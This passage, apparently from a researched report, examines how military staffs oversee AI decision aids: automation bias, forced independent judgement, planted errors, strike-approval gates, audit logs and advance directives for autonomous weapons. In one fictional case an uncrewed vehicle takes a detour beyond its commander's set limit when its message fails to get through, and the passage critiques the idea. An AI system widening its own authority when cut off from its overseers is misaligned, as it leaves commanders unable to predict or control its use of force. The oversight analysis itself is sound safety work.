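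The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that software should instead present evidence for and against each option a person is considering. At the river, the display might list the folded sections as evidence for a bridging company and the lack of an escort as evidence against it. An officer would have to weigh the evidence, and would know what to look for next. Reading takes longer as the number of options grows, so the method suits a choice between three explanations better than one between thousands of weapon pairings.

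A simpler compromise is to keep the recommendation but show it later.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Explanations alone do not reliably stop people from accepting wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In the second of the 2025 vehicle experiments, students trusted the software more when they could choose the level of detail than when they saw only the basic display, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. A useful explanation is therefore one that an officer can check quickly, such as a box drawn around a playground on a dated image, rather than a label such as "barracks, 92%".

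Cognitive forcing functions are procedures that interrupt automatic acceptance. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them: making people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, making them ask for it, and making them wait for it. Together, these reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the measures that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off and warns that too much disruption can raise mental load and lower performance. In a headquarters, officers who find a step frustrating will probably try to bypass it.

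The method can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Someone who has committed to a wrong answer may also defend it against good advice.

Asking reviewers to form their own view before reading the machine's recommendation works only for tasks they can do unaided. An analyst can look at an image and say whether the building seems to be a barracks, but nobody can solve a large weapon-pairing problem by hand. The extra step also takes time. If reading a recommendation takes one minute and forming an independent view takes three, the check takes four minutes instead of one. A headquarters could reserve this step for identifying targets, where a mistake does the most harm.

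### Slower gates, fresh evidence and dissent

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests adding friction, such as an extra click, to slow people down at critical points. An extra click takes little time, but an officer who makes it two hundred times a day will soon stop noticing it. A compulsory wait is similarly weak if the officer has nothing to do during it. A delay is more useful if it requires new work, such as getting a second person's judgement. Officers already know this principle from American rules for handling nuclear weapons, which require two qualified people. Reversible acts, such as sending a drone to look at a road, need no such delay.

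The new work should include evidence from outside the target file, and the cost of that lies more in sensors than in staff time. Suppose a drone needs 15 minutes to reach and photograph each building. At 340 targets a day, the average in Iran, checking every target this way would take

340 × 15 ÷ 60 = 85 drone-hours a day,

or between three and four drones in the air at all times. Commercial satellite images may be enough for buildings that change slowly, leaving the drones for places where people come and go.

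Red teams, groups that attack a plan as an enemy or critic would, are too slow to examine every target, but they can test the workflow, for instance by trying to get a false target through it with decoys or altered records. Their findings must be able to lead to changes. In the American war game Millennium Challenge in 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and limited what he could do. Research by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues suggests that people think more broadly when a colleague really disagrees than when someone plays devil's advocate. Protecting analysts who have real doubts may therefore be more useful than appointing someone to argue the other side.

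### Handing control back

People vary widely in how long they need to take over when software reaches its limits. In a driving-simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. An officer taking over during a battle will need far longer than a driver because there is more to understand.

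Pilots hand over an aircraft with a spoken exchange, so that both know who is flying. A headquarters could use a similar procedure when software hands control to an officer. The software would warn the officer before it reached its limit, list the actions in progress and any uncertain information, and hold anything irreversible until the officer confirmed taking over. The officer would then state the situation aloud in a sentence or two, which would also let colleagues correct any mistakes. This might take two minutes, so the warning has to come at least that early. That much warning isn't possible on a ship under missile attack, so the crew has to settle the handover rules beforehand.

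A simulation by Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, illustrates the danger of a late handover. In their model, the machine's authority changes with the operator's trust (T), shared situational awareness (S) and uncertainty in the environment (σ):

rate of change = 0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ.

Maathuis and Cools start with T = 0.40, S = 0.25 and σ = 0.35, which gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18. The machine's authority therefore rises at first, even though uncertainty is already high. Later, trust collapses and the machine abruptly loses its authority. The imagined operation, a cyber attack on air defences in a coastal city, passes the model's test of proportionality for only 44% of the planning window, so the plan has to be delayed, changed or abandoned. Maathuis and Cools chose the coefficients and tested no people, so the figures are not predictions.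 But they show how a rule meant to restrain a machine can do so too late, and then return the whole task to a person at a bad moment.

### Practising with planted errors

People who rarely see a machine fail are poor at noticing when it does. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An officer who reviews mostly correct recommendations faces a similar problem in spotting the wrong ones.

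In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues tested a remedy with 24 participants in a simulated process plant. Those who saw the software make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but the training did not remove the risk of following a false recommendation.

Airports have used a related method for years. Their X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons into pictures of real bags, then tell the screener whether the threat was planted. This keeps screeners alert and measures how much they catch. A targeting cell could do the same with files that contain a known mistake, provided the software makes it impossible for those files to reach a weapon. If reviewers caught 15 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. If they caught 75 of 100, the range would narrow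 to roughly 65% to 83%. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because someone who has learned to spot absurd grid references may still approve targeting a school that an old record describes as a barracks.

Explaining the software beforehand seems to help people use good advice. Pharmer and colleagues told students that their ship-navigation aid took account of the rules for avoiding collisions that they had just learned. These students followed the aid more and steered more safely than students in an earlier study. The aid had also changed between the studies, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

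Wider military education may reduce over-reliance too. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the same aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had given the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. West Point now teaches all cadets about AI, but the researchers could not prove that its teaching made the difference. People who choose an army career may already differ from others, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

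### Practising with the system off

Working without the software preserves skills and shows which have already faded. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Planning by hand for one working day a month would take up about 5% of a headquarters' working time.

Hinote (2024), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* that reverting to human-only command in battle "will not be acceptable" because it would slow operations too much. He wants staff to work "inside the loop", recognising when an algorithm departs from the commander's intent and correcting it while it keeps running. He is probably right that a force cannot switch everything off whenever one tool goes wrong. But staff can recognise a bad plan only if they know what a good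 one looks like, and planning by hand is one way to learn that. Jamming or a cyber attack could also disable the system and force a return to human-only command.

### Learning together

Hinote also proposes that the commander and staff train with the algorithms through repeated simulations before a war. In this process, which researchers call co-learning, people learn where the software is reliable, and the software adapts to their corrections. For example, a staff might find that a planning tool always underestimates the time needed to move a battery, and its developers could then retrain it on the staff's corrections.

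The evidence so far is limited. Maathuis and Cools cite a 2025 experiment in which people worked with a robot on simulated search and rescue. Structured co-learning improved participants' understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Software can also learn the staff's mistakes, particularly if it treats every approved strike as a correct one. Frequent model updates are another problem, so a headquarters could repeat a short set of exercises after each update, including the planted errors its reviewers missed most often.

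### A teammate or a tool

The idea that people and software learn together assumes that the software is something like a colleague. Endsley's committee defended this view in the National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming, which it wrote for the Air Force. A good teammate tells others what it is doing, notices when they are overloaded and warns them of trouble without being asked. The committee therefore called for research into transparency, shared awareness and training people and AI together.

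Shneiderman rejects the word "team" but accepts that software can be highly automated. He objects that designers who make software imitate a colleague may neglect clear controls, predictable behaviour and a visible record of what happened. A camera, for example, focuses automatically, but the photographer sees the result in the viewfinder and decides when to take the picture. On this view, a planning tool should not change its behaviour when it infers that the major is tired, because the major may not know it has changed.

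Some military writers want to go further than the committee. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe machines as moving from tools to teammates and argue that detailed human control will hold these machines back. They propose that people command capable machines as a commander does subordinates, by giving them an intent and limits. They concede that machines can satisfy several of the principles of this command style only in some contexts.

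In a 2019 experiment, James Walliser and colleagues found that presenting a partner as a teammate instead of a tool improved people's feelings and behaviour towards it, but not the team's performance. An exercise in which participants clarified goals and roles did improve performance. The label therefore seems to matter less than the work it prompts, a result both camps can use. The committee's ideas seem most useful for deciding when software should volunteer information. Shneiderman's are better for the point at which someone approves a strike, because the officer then needs software that behaves the same way each time, and feeling loyal to it has no benefit.

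### One strike-planning gate, redesigned

Suppose a database describes a building on a target list as a barracks. At the old approval step, the reviewer sees a card that reads "barracks, 92%", with ticks from three databases, a recommended bomb and an aircraft already assigned. The reviewer has about a minute to approve the strike with one click or fill in a form to refuse it.

The redesigned gate takes about 12 minutes. The times and limits are illustrative.

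| Step | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer must do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The oldest and newest images side by side, with dates but no label | Record what the building seems to be, or "cannot tell" | 3 minutes |
| Compare | The software's label and reasons, records grouped by original source, and a list of what it did not check | Explain any disagreement | 2 minutes |
| Verify | A search tool for sources outside the target file | Attach evidence of the building's use from the past three months | 5 minutes |
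| Decide | The plan, the expected harm to civilians and the effect of waiting | Pass the file to the commander, refuse it or send it back | 2 minutes |

If the building has become a school, the reviewer can notice the play area before reading the word "barracks". The three ticks from the old card now appear as a single source, because all three databases copied the same entry. The reviewer can refuse the file if there is no recent evidence, there are signs of civilian use, or there was too little time to check. Refusing takes as little effort as approving, and a lack of response is never treated as approval. A refusal releases the aircraft automatically and sends the disputed entry to the people who maintain the database.

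A commander who disagrees with a refusal can ask a second analyst to review the images without seeing the first reviewer's answer. This adds about another three minutes. Any approval lapses after six hours, or sooner if one of the records it was based on changes.

At 340 targets a day, this gate needs 68 hours of review daily. If reviewers are busy for no more than 70% of their time, that requires about 97 staff hours, or roughly 12 people working eight-hour shifts. An opening day with 1,000 targets would need about 36 such shifts, but planners usually prepare that list in advance, so the same 12 people could review it in three days. If one file in 50 contained a planted error, the headquarters would have about 20 results after three days at the average pace, enough for a first rough estimate of how often its reviewers miss errors.

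Nobody appears to have tested this combination of steps, and the laboratory results that support it come mostly from simpler tasks. An event like DASH could compare it with the old gate by giving reviewers using each method the same files, including some false ones, and then asking what they remembered about each target.

The gate would be too slow for a missile launcher that is about to fire. For such targets, live video can be the basis for the first judgement and also serve as the fresh evidence, and the commander can decide beforehand which kinds of target qualify for a shorter check. The bridging trucks might qualify if they were already at the water's edge, but a building from an old target list would not.

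## Effects on staffs, subordinate commanders and responsibility

Careful review of every target takes many trained staff, but military reformers want headquarters with far fewer people. Automation also lets senior commanders see and control more, and makes it harder to establish who really decided on a strike. It can therefore shift power and blame even if ranks and rules stay the same.

### The case for smaller staffs

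Most Western headquarters still divide their staff into numbered sections: 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for logistics and so on. The system took shape in the French army around Napoleon's time. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven’t changed much*, Benjamin Jensen, a scholar at CSIS and a US Army reserve officer, argues that these staffs have grown too large as war has spread to air, space and information. Large staffs take longer to coordinate, and their command posts are easy to find and hit, as Russian commanders have learned in Ukraine.

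Jensen wants AI agents to draft plans and update estimates, so that a smaller staff can spend its time asking what could go wrong. He says even basic language models sped up staff work in experiments he ran at Marine Corps University. His argument that a smaller headquarters is more likely to survive holds even if the software plans no better than people do, because fewer people and vehicles are easier to hide. However, the agents need computers and data links, and an enemy can detect or jam the links.

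### Three staffs, scored by language models

*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) compares three designs for such a staff. The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections but gives each one an AI agent and fewer people. At the river, the intelligence agent would pass the bridging company to the fires agent as a target, and officers would review both agents' work. In the Relational Staff, separate clusters of agents each write a complete plan, perhaps one to strike the trucks and another to defend the bank. The commander, or a few officers called "switchers", would choose between them. The Adaptive Staff is a small group that works through a planning agent, while other agents keep revising the plan as ammunition runs down or the enemy changes route.

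The study assessed these designs against three campaigns from Chinese military doctrine: a blockade, a wave of precision strikes and an amphibious landing. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini more than 200 texts on doctrine, history and sociology. The models helped devise the designs, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and scored them, apparently out of five. Experienced officers discussed the results in three workshops of about ten officers each.

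| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Precision strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen wrote in Defense One that the Adaptive Staff "outperformed alternatives in each case", but in the study the Relational Staff scored highest against the landing. The Adaptive Staff's three scores also average 4.23, not the 4.39 given as its overall score, while the averages for the other two staffs are correct. If the overall score and the first two scores are right, and each campaign counts equally, the Adaptive Staff's landing score should be about 4.70, which is higher than the Relational Staff's. The Adaptive Staff ranks first overall with either average.

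A more serious weakness is that nobody worked in any of these staffs, and the models were scoring descriptions they had helped to write. Each design received 90 scores and the differences are statistically significant, but this is more like asking three people the same question thirty times than asking ninety people once. The scores show that the models' preferences were fairly consistent, not that the preferred staff would plan well. The models may also have favoured a design called "adaptive" because the scenarios stressed disruption.

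The score tables include no conventional staff either, so they can't support the study's claim that small staffs produced more viable options faster than traditional ones. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative", and their main recommendation is a series of war games between rival staff designs. According to CSIS's summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office supported the work. Strohmeyer works at Scale AI, which supplied the study's software platform.

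Jensen and Strohmeyer's discussion of weaknesses is more useful than their scores. A Relational Staff would depend on a few switchers whom an enemy could kill, blackmail or deceive, and whom the force could not quickly replace. An Adaptive Staff might wait too long for updates, or revise its plan so often that the commander could no longer trace the reason for a recommendation. They suggest that human discretion could matter more than speed early in a blockade, and cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They concede that handing planning to agents risks losing what officers learn by planning.

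### Where future reviewers would come from

All three designs need officers who can audit a machine's recommendation and take over when the network fails. Today's senior planners learned to do this partly in junior staff jobs, which agents would mostly replace.

Suppose that one in ten officers who start in junior planning posts later becomes good enough to catch a subtle error in a machine's plan. An army that needs 20 new officers with this skill every year has to place 200 juniors a year in those posts. If automation cuts the intake to 50, the army will get only five. The shortage would appear only ten or fifteen years later, as the last large intake retired, and rebuilding the supply would take just as long.

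The figures are invented and may overstate the loss. Juniors in a small staff would spend less time on slides and might work more closely with the commander. They could also practise on more simulated crises in a month than a headquarters handles in a year. Jensen and Strohmeyer want military schools to teach AI and run war games continually. No army has worked with AI agents long enough to show whether better training can make up for fewer posts.

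In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, favours automating much of the work of officials there who write papers and coordinate decisions. But he warns that too much automation will weaken critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. He would let software route tasks to the right office, which he expects it to do better than people, but officials would still frame each problem themselves before asking a model for help.

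Canter describes a real task that failed at every stage. A departing deputy signed the order without naming anyone to contact, several offices passed it to one another for weeks, and the plan relied on technical infrastructure that did not exist. He thinks automation would have helped with the routing and some of the analysis, but would probably have given a bad idea more legitimacy.

Routing can also affect who has a say. Canter suggests that software might skip some offices when delay would do more harm than incomplete coordination. An office that never receives a plan can't object to it, so whoever writes the routing rules gains power over the decision. Canter recommends that humans write explicit routing rules, so that officials can later find out why the software left an office out.

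### Who decides when everyone sees the same map

Under mission command, a commander states the intent and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the 19th century, did much to develop this approach because armies had spread over areas too large for one commander to direct. Better communications weaken that reason for delegating.

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear that commanders will turn from coaches, who guide their subordinates, into chess players, who move every piece themselves. A general at a regional headquarters who sees the same picture as a squad may be tempted to direct the squad personally. For example, a general hundreds of kilometres away might see enemy bridging trucks at a river and order an immediate strike on them, when the battalion commander may have been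 waiting for the trucks to reveal where the enemy's tanks were. The strike would succeed, but the battalion would lose its best chance of finding the main force.

Simonetti and Tripodi expect political leaders to feel the same temptation. A leader with a live picture and precise weapons may bypass the staff's advice, or start a preventive war "not because they must but because they can". Their evidence comes mainly from the history of doctrine and technology, which explains the temptation better than it shows how often commanders give in to it.

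*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, by contrast, argues that armies with a tradition of delegation could use AI to empower junior leaders, because software that filters reports and compares options can give a small unit some of the help that once required a large staff. The article quotes a prediction from the 1990s that mission command would die with the last non-digital company command. Three decades later, most Western armies still profess mission command, though putting it into practice is harder.

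The article also offers a good test of whether an army delegates, which is whether subordinates can choose their own methods. NATO's definition refers to "decentralised execution", but even Russia's rigid system leaves execution to subordinates. Ukrainian and foreign observers credited the freedom to choose methods with much of Ukraine's tactical success early in the 2022 invasion. Their view supports mission command, but it is weak evidence that AI strengthens it.

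The case for local decisions is strongest when communications fail. A battalion cut off from its division by jamming can't ask for instructions, and the division can't interfere. If the battalion's own computers can run the planning software, the battalion can combine video from its drones with the last shared map and the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a force that delegates decisions is harder to paralyse than one that needs a constant link. But a battalion whose superiors made every decision while the links worked will have had little practice in making its own. Generals who want subordinates to be able to decide during jamming would have to let them make decisions at other times too.

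Software could also centralise decisions without any general ordering it. The article on military decision-making predicts that junior leaders under time pressure will follow AI recommendations with little scrutiny. If fifty battalions use one model with the same priorities, their commanders may be formally free to choose but all choose the option it ranks highest. Whoever set those priorities would then hold much of the real authority. Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that commanders may become agents of "advanced AI systems". Soldiers may resist that arrangement. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which American cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed machines than in teams where machines directed people.

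Neither side appears to have measured the effect on real commanders. An exercise could measure it by giving some higher headquarters the full live picture and others only periodic reports, then recording how often each overruled a subordinate and whether this helped. Cutting the links halfway through would show which group's subordinates coped better alone.

### What an approval proves

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Oliverio reports that several witnesses, including Anna Mysyshyn, doubted that a person's approval was enough to show control. Mysyshyn said that AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International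 USA said that a faster kill chain makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised meaningful judgement.

In *Meaningful human command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023) argues that moral responsibility requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act. An approval log can look normal even when all three are absent. The officer may have felt unable to refuse because of automation momentum, may not have known that the image was seven years old, and may have had only fifteen seconds to act.

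Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a competent, well-meaning soldier who has lost awareness and control because the system leaves people such a small role. A "bad apple", by contrast, knowingly does wrong. Other researchers call the cooked apple's position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

If the reviewer is excused, others involved in the strike should not automatically be excused too. Hepworth and colleagues argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of an autonomous weapon. That is true but of limited help to an investigator. The chain behind one strike may include the official who maintained the database, the engineer who set a detection threshold, the commander who decided the pace and the officer who approved the target. Each had some responsibility,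 but the investigator still has to work out who could have stopped the strike and had reason to. After a strike like the one in Minab, that person may well not be the one who carried it out.

A court can punish a commander but not a machine, which is one reason to keep a person answerable. Canter fears that agencies will deflect blame onto the computer. Punishing the last person to click would be almost as bad, because it would give senior officials little reason to fix the system.

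### Records for a later audit

Joseph Chapa told the hearing that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend audit trails that trace how AI agents reach their advice. Chapa also wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference and what happens when it fails in a particular environment.

| Question | Record |
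|---|---|
| What did the software know? | The data as they stood at the time, with dates and original sources |
| How did it reach its advice? | Model version, settings, instructions and the result of each step |
| What did the reviewer see? | The actual display, including warnings and any options left out |
| What did the reviewer do? | Files opened, time spent on each, changes and objections |
| Could the reviewer have refused? | Deadline, length of the queue, legal authority and the fate of earlier refusals |
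| What happened next? | Damage assessments and any corrections to the data |

The headquarters has to save the data and the advice when the advice is given, because staff may later correct the database and a language model may answer differently if an investigator runs it again. The model could also write a convincing explanation afterwards that has little to do with what produced the original recommendation.

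Patterns across many approvals can reveal more than one file. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 60 in a row are all correct is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%.

An officer who approved 60 machine recommendations in a row probably missed an error if the machine is often wrong. If only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, there is about a 55% chance that all 60 were correct, so the officer's record is unremarkable. An auditor needs an independent estimate of the error rate, such as one from planted errors, before drawing conclusions about the officer.

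Detailed logs have disadvantages. Officers who expect an investigation may open every file for two minutes without reading it. An enemy who stole the logs would learn which targets the headquarters was considering and how it checks them. An office outside the command should probably hold a protected copy of the logs, because the command may be the subject of an investigation.

### Commanding by directives written in advance

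For some weapons, nobody can approve each action as it happens. A cyber defence may act in milliseconds, an undersea drone may be out of contact for weeks, and a swarm may make too many decisions for one person to follow. Devitt proposes exercising human judgement before the mission, when a commander would work with lawyers, engineers and operational experts to write an "advance control directive" that sets out what the machine may do. She calls this meaningful human command, as opposed to continuous control.

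The team would first rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until people could follow the decisions. The directive would then describe the machine, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for each function. During the mission, the machine would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, act within its limits, and hand over a record when contact resumes. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

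Deciding in advance through a signed directive lets people think for days about a choice that would otherwise be made in seconds, and an investigator can later see from the directive who allowed what. The people who prepare the directive have to make sure the commander sees accurate test results, because a commander who signs on the basis of misleading ones has no more control than a reviewer with an outdated file.

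The main objection is that conditions change after the commander signs. Devitt takes her model from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. She acknowledges extensive evidence that these directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change unpredictably. War is at least as unpredictable, and Moltke warned that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

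Suppose a directive written on Monday lets a drone attack vehicles on a certain bridge at night because only the enemy's army uses it. On Tuesday, a nearby town comes under fire and families flee across the bridge in lorries. That night the drone detects the lorries and attacks them, as the directive allows. Its commander would have changed the directive if anyone had been able to contact the drone.

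Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind, and that commanders can restrict it to functions they can plan for. This works fairly well for a torpedo aimed at a warship in open sea. In the case of the bridge, the machine's inability to change its mind makes matters worse, because the situation requires a change of mind. A rule that the machine must stop when conditions change helps only if its sensors can detect the change. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that is 95% confident it sees a truck when it is looking at cardboard.

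Short expiry dates would reduce the danger. If the chance of an important change is 10% each day, a one-day directive has a 10% chance of going out of date before it expires. For a seven-day directive, the chance is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

But an undersea drone on a month-long patrol can't come back every day for new orders, and Devitt designed the directive partly for such missions.

Hepworth and colleagues use the term "meaningful human command" for a more flexible arrangement, in which the machine interprets the commander's intent instead of following a fixed list. In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the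 detour anyway, and the commander approves when contact resumes.

Most people would want an ambulance to go beyond its set limits if nobody answered. A weapon that did so would be much more alarming, since a dead radio link would in effect widen its authority. A flexible machine copes better with change, but its commander is less able to predict what it will do. Fixed, narrow limits seem safer for the use of force, with an order to hold fire when the situation falls outside them, although the weapon will sometimes let a real target escape.

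### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States may soon have a senior headquarters that must settle such questions. Defense Secretary Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) became public around the end of September 2026. The command is separate from the US Army's existing Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. In early October, Tucker (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that AUTOWARCOM would have a big task but would not be starting from scratch.

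In early December 2026, AUTOWARCOM was still only a plan, with an initial capability due by 1 October 2027. Its effect on responsibility will depend on whether it directs operations itself or prepares drones and crews for the regional commands. If it prepares them, AUTOWARCOM might set a swarm's default limits and Central Command might launch the swarm. If the swarm then hit the wrong building, each headquarters could blame the other unless they had agreed beforehand who could change the limits and who had to sign for them.
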